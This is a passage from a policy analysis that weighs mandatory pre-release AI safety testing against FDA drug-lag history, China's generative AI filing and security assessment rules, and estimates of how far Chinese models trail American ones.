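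Peltzman's model can't rule out any of these explanations, because it includes only measures of demand and counts whatever they don't explain as an effect of the law. It also relies on just 15 years of data, but it does reproduce the steep fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed.

Grabowski and colleagues proposed using Britain as a control, since it had similar drug companies but different rules. Peltzman had already made a rough version of this comparison. The ratio of new drugs introduced in the United States to those introduced in Britain fell by 54%, from 1.13 in 1960–61 to 0.52 in 1966–71. Fear after thalidomide or a shortage of easy discoveries would have affected both countries, and Europe had more reason to fear thalidomide.

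Peltzman's model implies a larger fall of about 66% over the same years. Together, the two figures suggest that the law caused most, but not all, of the decline. Peltzman would reply that the British comparison understates the effect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and may have dropped drugs that couldn't win approval there.

### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can delay or reject something good. A stricter standard reduces the first error and increases the second, and only a better test reduces both. A Cato Institute essay on drug regulation describes one camp that thinks the FDA approves drugs too readily and another that thinks it rejects them too readily, with no obvious way to decide between them.

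Regulators have a strong incentive to be too strict. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and they have doctors and lawyers. When someone dies because a drug had not been approved, the death is usually recorded as caused by the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. Schmidt complained, according to Econlib, that congressional hearings punished the FDA for approvals and never for delays. Wardell gives a more defensible reason for caution in *Controls of Drug Utilization*: an approved drug can go from a small trial to millions of patients almost overnight.

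A simple model shows how much this incentive can matter. Let h be the chance that a product is harmful, B its benefit if it is good and L the loss if it is harmful. A regulator that counts both errors fairly approves the product if:

(1 − h) × B > h × L

If the loss from a harmful product (L) is four times the benefit from a safe one (B), the regulator should approve any product with less than a 20% chance of being harmful. But if people blame the regulator ten times as much for harm it allowed as for benefits it withheld, it will act as though L were ten times larger and approve only products with less than about a 2.4% chance of being harmful. The public will lose all the products between those two thresholds, even though their expected benefits outweigh their expected harms.

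An AI regulator would feel less of this pressure. When a model is delayed, its rich developer can complain, and the developer's customers already know what the previous version could do. Users protested the same night Fable 5 went offline. The harm from a bad approval may also be harder to trace, since investigators would have to establish that an attacker used a particular model and could not have succeeded without it. Some costs of delay would stay hidden, but an AI regulator could plausibly end up too lenient, especially if it depended on the companies for access and expertise.

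### How the lag shrank

By mid-1974 Wardell and Lasagna already saw the gap narrowing, and Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared. The gap then stopped narrowing. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, counted 114 drugs introduced first in Britain and 41 introduced first in the United States, and put the average lag at 1.9 years in both halves of the period. *The drug lag issue*, a 1992 literature review, also reported long delays in Sweden and Norway.

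After Congress introduced user fees and review deadlines in the 1990s, the FDA became faster than its European counterparts at reviewing drugs. Downing and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012, compared new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010. Of the 190 approved in both the United States and Europe, the FDA approved 121 first. Its median review took 322 days, and the European Medicines Agency's took 366.

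Higher American prices give companies a reason to apply in the United States first, and some of the reversal may reflect that rather than faster work by the FDA. But companies had to prove efficacy throughout this period, so the lag in approvals resulted mostly from how the FDA carried out its reviews rather than from the requirement itself.

The pandemic also showed how valuable speed can be. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits by improving health and helping the wider economy. An ordinary review timetable would have done great harm that year, even if it was reasonable for a new sleeping pill. Patients waiting for an approved treatment may also turn to unproven, unregulated ones. AI customers could similarly switch to an untested open-weight model.

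### How far the comparison holds for AI

People use the FDA analogy on both sides of the AI debate. The Washington Examiner used it to oppose required approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on Carpenter and Ezell's "An FDA for AI", argues for taking an approval system for frontier AI seriously. But the paper also lists groundwork that governments should pursue before applying one.

**Testing time.** Clinical trials take years, while most dangerous-capability tests take days or weeks, which considerably weakens the case against AI testing. A 30-day review is about 3% as long as Britain's 2.8-year lead on the drugs it had first. By Wardell and Lasagna's figures, delaying the safer sleeping pill by 30 days would have caused about 20 deaths, compared with roughly 1,200 over five years. AI testing delays would be much closer to drug delays if a law required a new uplift study for every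 model.

Testing is also less likely to stop a developer from building a frontier model at all. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year. If it spent all of that on ten models and charged the developers, each would pay $8 million. Some proposals would apply only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing. The charge would be 8% of that threshold, and a far smaller share of what the largest companies spend. The cost of drug trials, by contrast, rose almost tenfold in a decade, and companies had to pay for many failures for each success.

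A patient who takes a new drug receives most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. Wardell and Lasagna therefore argued that a doctor who knows the patient can often judge better than a national committee. That reasoning doesn't work for an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital or make a virus, because the victims never agreed to the risk and had no doctor to advise them. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it weakens the argument against AI testing. Drugs can also harm people who didn't choose to take them, as thalidomide did when it injured children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. If an AI model endangers only its user, the case for leaving the choice to that user is about as strong as it is for medicines.

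Leading AI models are overtaken much faster than drugs become obsolete, which helps the case against mandatory testing. Peltzman assumed that a new drug might stay useful for 15 years or longer, and a three-year delay takes up a fifth of a 15-year life. A 30-day delay takes up more than half the time that a typical leading AI model stays in the lead. Drugs also have a fixed formula, so one set of trials can support many years of sales, while an AI developer that released a model every 90 days would need about 60 reviews over 15 years.

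The loss to the public is smaller than this suggests, because users still have the previous model, whereas a patient with no effective treatment has no substitute. The rapid replacement of models therefore strengthens the developers' commercial complaint much more than it does the claim that delays harm the public.

In a clinical trial, a drug must beat a placebo. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, and METR could not get a reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, requiring it causes delay and prevents little harm, so this difference between drug and AI testing strengthens the case against mandatory AI testing.

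Drug testing was less settled in 1962 than it looks now, however. Even in 1975, Wardell and Lasagna complained that nobody had defined safety and efficacy precisely enough to measure them. They had run a trial comparing two forms of the painkiller methadone in 100 patients, and calculated that it had less than a 10% chance of detecting a 20% difference. A reliable answer would have required 4,500 patients, which would have taken 52 years at their clinic's pace.

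The critics' best evidence is also mainly about requirements to prove efficacy. Most AI testing proposals have no such requirement and would not, for example, make OpenAI prove that a model writes good software before selling it. A dangerous-capability test is closer to the safety review that American drugs faced from 1938 to 1962, when companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year, or to the British system that critics of the FDA admired.

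The same is true of a newer argument in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which concludes that the FDA does more harm than good. Part of its evidence is that doctors often prescribe approved drugs for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, in a relatively unregulated market. But those drugs have already passed a safety review, so good results from such prescribing are a reason to doubt efficacy rules and are consistent with a rule that tests AI models only for serious dangers.

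Recalling a drug takes time once it is in pharmacies and homes, but a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Quick withdrawal makes it safer to release first and fix problems later, which strengthens the case against mandatory testing for hosted models. Wardell and Lasagna argued similarly that the United States paid too little attention to what happened after a drug was approved. Britain, by contrast, had 80 part-time doctors following up reports of side effects.

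A quick withdrawal helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Asthma deaths rose sharply among young people in Britain in the 1960s, apparently because patients were overusing inhalers, and critics said the surveillance system could have saved lives by giving more weight to an Australian warning three years earlier. Even after a hosted model is withdrawn, an attacker may keep what it has already produced, including working malicious code. Open-weight models are harder to withdraw than drugs, because pharmacists can return unopened bottles but the developer can't recall copies of the model.

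## China's own security assessment before launch

China has required a check before launch since 2023, although opponents of American testing assume that Chinese developers don't have to wait in the same way. Companies must assess the safety of chatbots and similar public services and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. According to the regulator's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the process by October 31.

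China's assessment covers different dangers and different releases than the tests proposed in Washington. Both differences affect how much it slows Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

### Which services have to file

The security assessment requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which China Briefing's *China's Interim Measures to Regulate Generative AI Services* (2023) describes as China's first effort to regulate the technology. The requirement applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover almost any general-purpose chatbot open to the Chinese public.

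Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment but does not specify the test. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, identifies the technical document TC260-003 as the standard for carrying it out. Under that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee, a company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for legal compliance must all sign the report.

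The company then applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national administration completes the filing. If a company builds an app on somebody else's filed model, the local office registers the app without a separate national filing. Local offices had registered 955 apps this way by the end of October. Apps on the market must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

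Under TC260's document, companies that rely on another firm's foundation model should also choose one that has been filed. A Chinese start-up that follows this guidance can't build a public service on an American model that hasn't been filed.

### What the test contains

TC260's document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The text of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped design it.

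Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups, and set a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, spreading false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
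| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers about medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, and the company must update it at least once a month. Staff check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software checks its answers to another random sample of at least 1,000. To pass, at least 90% of the answers in each sample must be free of all 31 risks.

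The 2024 version specified two software checks of 1,000 questions each, one using keywords and the other a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). The 2025 standard lets companies combine the two. In both versions the pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't meet it by filtering out bad answers afterwards.

A model could avoid most political mistakes by refusing to talk about politics, so there are separate tests for refusals. The company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Staff test the model on at least 300 from each. It must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

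Companies must also check their training data. Under the 2025 standard, staff check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use that source.

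The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one of them. Suppose a company has a bank of 2,000 questions, including the minimum 20 on trade secrets. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point and could easily pass. A model that failed every question on socialist core values would lose about 20 points and fail, because that group makes up at least 400 of the 2,000 questions. The test therefore works well for checking whether a model broadly follows China's political rules, but it can easily miss a single rare but serious fault.

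Missing a target does not necessarily end an application. TC260's 2024 document lets a company report that it doesn't meet a requirement if it explains why and describes how it plans to comply. The overall verdict is then that the service partially meets the requirements. It is unclear how often officials accept such a verdict.

### How long filing takes

The checks need not take long. If staff spend two minutes on each of the 1,600 answers they have to read and one minute on each of 4,000 training items, the checks would take about 120 hours, or three days for five people. Writing the questions, documenting the data and preparing the report would take much longer the first time, but a company can reuse much of that work for its next model.

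The official review has sometimes taken far longer than the testing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023. Regulators spent part of that time writing the rules, so the figure overstates how long they took to examine each service. Sheehan thinks approval was essentially a licence at first and has since become more like registration.

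He doesn't estimate the current wait in days. He says the tests still take companies a lot of employee hours, nearly all spent on political and social content. Companies can do that work while they finish the product, but they still have to wait for officials to process the application.

In China, 748 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them in that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 completed it in the first ten months of 2026. The regulator publishes new figures every two months. The figures below for January to April come from Digital Policy Alert, those for May and June from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for July and August from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

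| Period in 2026 | New services filed nationally | New apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 48 | 46 |
| March and April | 72 | 49 |
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

This growth fits Sheehan's account of an easier process, but it could also mean that more companies are applying. The wait depends on how many applications are in the queue. When applications arrive about as fast as officials complete them:

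services waiting = filings completed per day × average wait in days

Officials completed 133 filings in the 61 days of September and October, or about 2.2 a day. At that rate, about 65 services would be in the queue at any time if the average wait were 30 days, and about 390 if it were 180 days. The regulator's notices count only completed filings, so they are consistent with either wait. Waiting times have probably fallen since 2023, mainly because officials now have written standards and three years of practice, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published counts.

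A company may also go through the full process less often than it releases a model. Both versions of the standard call for a new in-house assessment after an important update, but neither requires the company to wait for official approval of the result. The regulator's latest notice lists 133 new filings in two months and a change to only one existing filing. Some companies probably file a major new model as a new service, while others upgrade an existing service and test it themselves.

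How often companies have to file could matter more than how long each review takes. For example, if filing a chatbot took 60 days and its developer then upgraded the underlying model four times without filing again, the five releases would be delayed by a total of 60 days, an average of 12 days each. An American rule that held back every new frontier model for 30 days would delay five releases by a total of 150 days, even though each review would be half as long.

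### What the assessment leaves out

The Chinese test mainly checks the content a model produces, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standards, links them to the leadership's fear that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable (CSET, 2025).

There is some overlap, since instructions for a terrorist attack, for example, would presumably count as promoting terrorism. But the assessment doesn't require anyone to test whether the model can break into a network when given tools, or to run an uplift study. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for such dangers, because nobody would accept a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon one time in ten.

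TC260's 2024 document tells companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it includes none of these dangers among the 31 risks and sets no questions or pass marks for them. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the warning.

The 2024 document also limits the system geographically, because it defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public within the People's Republic of China. In Chinese legal usage, this excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A model that a company uses only internally, or sells only abroad, falls outside the definition. The 2025 standard refers simply to "the public", and it is unclear whether the drafters meant to widen the scope.

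Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to counting Chinese filing as an equal delay. The main requirements in both documents apply to service providers and set no conditions for publishing a model's weights. A developer might therefore have to wait before opening a new chatbot to users in Shanghai while customers in California are already running the same model on their own computers. If Chinese developers release weights this way, the filing system slows them least in the markets where they compete with American companies.

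How strictly officials enforce the standard is also uncertain. CSET doubts that companies will follow all of it while racing to produce new models. Much of the enforcement seems to happen after launch. The first phase of a 2026 government campaign took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits and Tree. At the end of June, the national and local lists together held fewer than 1,600 services and apps. Some of the 14,000 may have broken rules unrelated to filing, but the number suggests that many products either skip the check or break the rules after passing it.

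### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Companies could test for dangerous capabilities without being legally required to. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for evidence of safety testing for 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The result was available by launch day for nine models, about 1%.

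SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. Companies may still have tested them privately, and the assessment reports they submit to the government would not show up in a search of public documents. The count also goes back to 2021, two years before the Interim Measures, and weights minor releases and flagship models equally. A count restricted to the most capable recent models would be more useful for comparing Chinese and American practice.

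The figures still give reason to doubt that leading Chinese developers routinely spend weeks on the kind of testing that METR or Britain's AI Security Institute does. A company that had paid for a demanding outside evaluation and received a good result would usually want foreign customers to know. If private testing is as rare as published testing, a compulsory American test for dangerous capabilities would impose work that most Chinese models do not currently undergo.

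### The new rules of 2026

On July 13, 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new AI safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre considered current frameworks inadequate. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a model many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail.

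That would improve on a fixed list of questions, especially for finding jailbreaks. But the plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the existing standard, and none of its six headings is about cyberattacks or weapons. The centre presents the benchmark as a way to help companies comply. The July announcement does not require models to pass it before release, so for now the benchmark adds little to the wait before a Chinese launch.

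Export rules could have a larger effect abroad. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk (2026), 14 would be banned from export and the other 26 would need a licence. The proposal was open for comment for a month, but with immediate effect companies must register any export of these technologies in advance, including exports already under way.

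Registration is required when a Chinese company sells one of the technologies abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or passes into foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

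Under the proposed licensing rule, a company would need permission to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- **Computing:** The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same level that American state laws use. As of October 20, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
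- **Size:** It has at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns during training. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 qualified, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek's largest models were still below the line.
- **Capability:** It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, use in a particular field, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

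The capability condition would be hard to apply before a release, because most public rankings appear only after people have tried a model. A developer trying to comply would have to guess how its model would rank. Rankings also differ, and the draft doesn't specify which ones count.

If the ministry decides that publishing weights is an export, developers would need a licence to publish China's most important open-weight models. This would directly delay foreign users' access, which the content assessment apparently does not. A developer could perhaps avoid the requirement by keeping the weights in China and selling access over the internet, since customers of a hosted model never receive the underlying technology. The rule might then change how Chinese companies sell abroad more than it delays their sales.

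In the short term, the proposal could even speed up releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so a company with a nearly finished model above one of the thresholds has a reason to publish it before the final rule takes effect. A company that rushed to do so would probably spend less time on safety testing.

The export rules also serve a different purpose from the tests proposed in the United States. Many are meant to keep valuable Chinese technology under domestic control, and others to protect state security. Neither aim requires officials to check whether a model is safe for foreigners to use, so a licence could take months without protecting the recipient any better.

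Officials may go further. Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to the ChinaTalk article *China's Mythos Moment* (not the podcast of the same title). The article describes three deliberately fictional scenarios for how Beijing might respond to the first Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the first, officials let the developer release it as usual. In the second, they give it first to ministries and trusted companies, much as Anthropic did with its own partners. In the third, they keep it secret inside laboratories and government offices. The last two would delay a release for longer than most American proposals would.

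Sheehan thinks China is well prepared to add cyberattacks to the dangers it tests for, because it already has officials who handle AI filings and companies used to submitting test results. Whether it will do so before a serious incident is much harder to predict.

### How a Chinese delay affects the American lead

Supporters of an American test sometimes answer the competitiveness argument by pointing out that China regulates its companies too. That is a fair reply to the claim that Chinese developers can launch a chatbot whenever they like. It is a weaker reply to the worry about losing the lead, because the lead measured today already reflects whatever delay China's filing system causes. The relevant comparison is how much each country's delay changes.

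In the earlier example, a 30-day shift cut a 210-day American lead to 180 days. That result is the same whether Chinese developers currently wait three days or 90 for their own regulator. The lead would stay at 210 days only if China also added 30 days, for example by requiring a cyber test before companies could publish a model's weights.

Opponents of an American requirement are right that existing Chinese rules would not cancel out a new American delay. Their argument is weaker if it assumes that Chinese rules will stay the same. The export proposal and the reported discussions about foreign access suggest that officials in Beijing are willing to slow the spread of their best models when they see a reason to. If the United States and China agreed to add similar tests at the same time, the tests could have almost no effect on the lead, though each government would have to trust that the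 other was enforcing its test.

Chinese companies have gone on releasing large numbers of models under the filing system, but this also does not show that a check before launch is harmless. Nobody knows how many more models they would have released, or how much sooner, without the filing system. Their development depends on other things too, such as access to advanced chips. For the same reasons, the system cannot be blamed for Chinese developers being behind.

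Chinese companies waited longest in 2023, when officials were still writing the rules and working through the first applications. An American agency could easily cause the same kind of delay if it had to start reviewing models before it had settled on its tests and hired enough staff, even if a typical review later took only a few weeks.

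## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to nine months, mainly because researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when a Chinese model had caught up. Some of the estimates are forecasts.

### Turning a lead into months

Epoch AI's method starts with the score of the best Chinese model on a given day. It then looks back for the last day on which the best American model scored no higher:

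lag = today − last day on which the best American score was no higher than today's best Chinese score

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The best American models had scored about 150 since August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top American score to 153.5 on November 18, 2025. The United States therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level 153 days, or about five months, before China reached it.

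The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. If none had appeared by May 28, the lag would have reached 191 days. A comparison made on the day of a Chinese release therefore measures the lag at its lowest. If China produces a new best model every two months, the average lag is about a month longer than the lag on release days.

The lag also depends on what counts as a tie, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. If those two count as tied, the next better American model was GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, and the lag falls to 130 days. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores only 2.6 points more, the next better American model came on February 5, and the lag falls to 74 days.

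### Seven months or four

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

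Epoch AI's other well-known figure, four months, is how far open-weight models from any country trailed closed ones between January and May 2026. It is a fair proxy for China's lag, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it uses a more generous rule for catching up. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of those estimates. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

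Six or seven months is a better reading of the 2026 data than four. The average difference in early 2026 was 8 points, and the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which works out at about seven months. The gap between the seven-month and four-month estimates is not good evidence that China nearly halved the lead in early 2026, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so that lag had grown slightly.

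If progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months also becomes a larger gap in ability. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without step-by-step reasoning, it would be 3.5 points.

### What government testers found

The American testing centre, CAISI, treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures:

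chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

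*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It reports results on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the Chinese model that AISI rated highest. Z.ai, its developer, is based in Beijing and is also known as Zhipu.

| Chinese model | Test | Similar American model | Approximate lag |
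|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
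| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But on AISI's main simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best American models at hacking even at release, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks, though the network tests are closer to a real attack.

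The cyber results also can't show how long China will take to make the next advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match them.

### Tests that developers can prepare for

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misreported its scores, since CAISI reproduced its score on a public science test. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a public set of maths problems, 96% to 94%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

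Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, either deliberately or by training on similar problems. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its index may understate the American lead. But American companies also choose flattering results. An unsigned analysis by SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This is a reason to discount every developer's figures, but it doesn't show how well the models do on private tests.

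CAISI works for the US government, which would like American models to be ahead, so its estimate of an eight-month gap calls for some caution. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber ability agrees with AISI's. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Estimates of the gap disagreed most in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out on June 9, so by that ranking Moonshot was at most five weeks behind Anthropic's public models.

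A week later, the two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. The assessment covered only hacking and did not convert these results into a lag in months. Both findings can be true, since users' votes reward pleasant and useful answers, and most users never ask a model to carry out a long cyberattack. The harder tests are better evidence in a dispute about national security.

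### Release gap and capability gap

All these estimates measure the release gap, which is the lead of one country's models over another's counted from public release dates. The capability gap is the same lead measured on the best models each side has, released or not. If both sides finish models some time before releasing them, then:

capability gap = release gap + time American developers hold a model back − time Chinese developers hold a model back

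If an American developer held a model back for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a Chinese developer held back a comparable model for two months, the capability gap at that level would be two months longer than the release gap.

ChinaTalk considers two months a reasonable allowance because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. This is one writer's judgment, and few outsiders know what Chinese companies have in-house. Waiting for China's regulator to process a filing would also lengthen the time Chinese models stay in-house. Still, American companies probably held models back longer than Chinese companies in 2026, given that year's American delays.

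The release gap matters for commercial competition, such as when a company is losing customers to DeepSeek. For military concerns such as secret cyberweapons, the capability gap matters more, and a wait before public release does not directly reduce it.

### The reports of November 2026

The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives several estimates from the autumn. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind, and Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which may explain part of the 18-point gap.

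Forecasts for 2027 were more dramatic. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story of November 26, describes two pressures on Chinese developers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to block distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

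According to Reuters' unnamed sources, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. One source thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until about the middle of 2027.

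Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind in January 2027, when Moonshot would have released Kimi K4 on its usual schedule. If K4 came out in July instead, and no other Chinese company released a better model in the meantime, the lag would reach 13 months just before the release. That is an extreme case, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others would have half a year to release a better model themselves.

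Moonshot may also keep some of its overseas computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, and that officials will decide case by case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the gap to widen in the near term. He thinks blocking distillation will affect minor updates first, while losing computing power will mainly affect the big training runs behind new flagships. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said the effect would vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than others do. He called 2027 critical for learning whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

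Tom's Hardware also reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if the measures against distillation work. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the same number to DeepSeek's own researchers, who reportedly estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. Both reports probably draw on the same internal estimate, so they don't confirm each other. Distillation also hadn't been cut off completely by late November. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had responded to the new safeguards by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

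American developers were also slowing down. Pauses like those OpenAI and Anthropic took that autumn would shorten the lag once Chinese models reached the level at which the Americans had paused.

### A range to use

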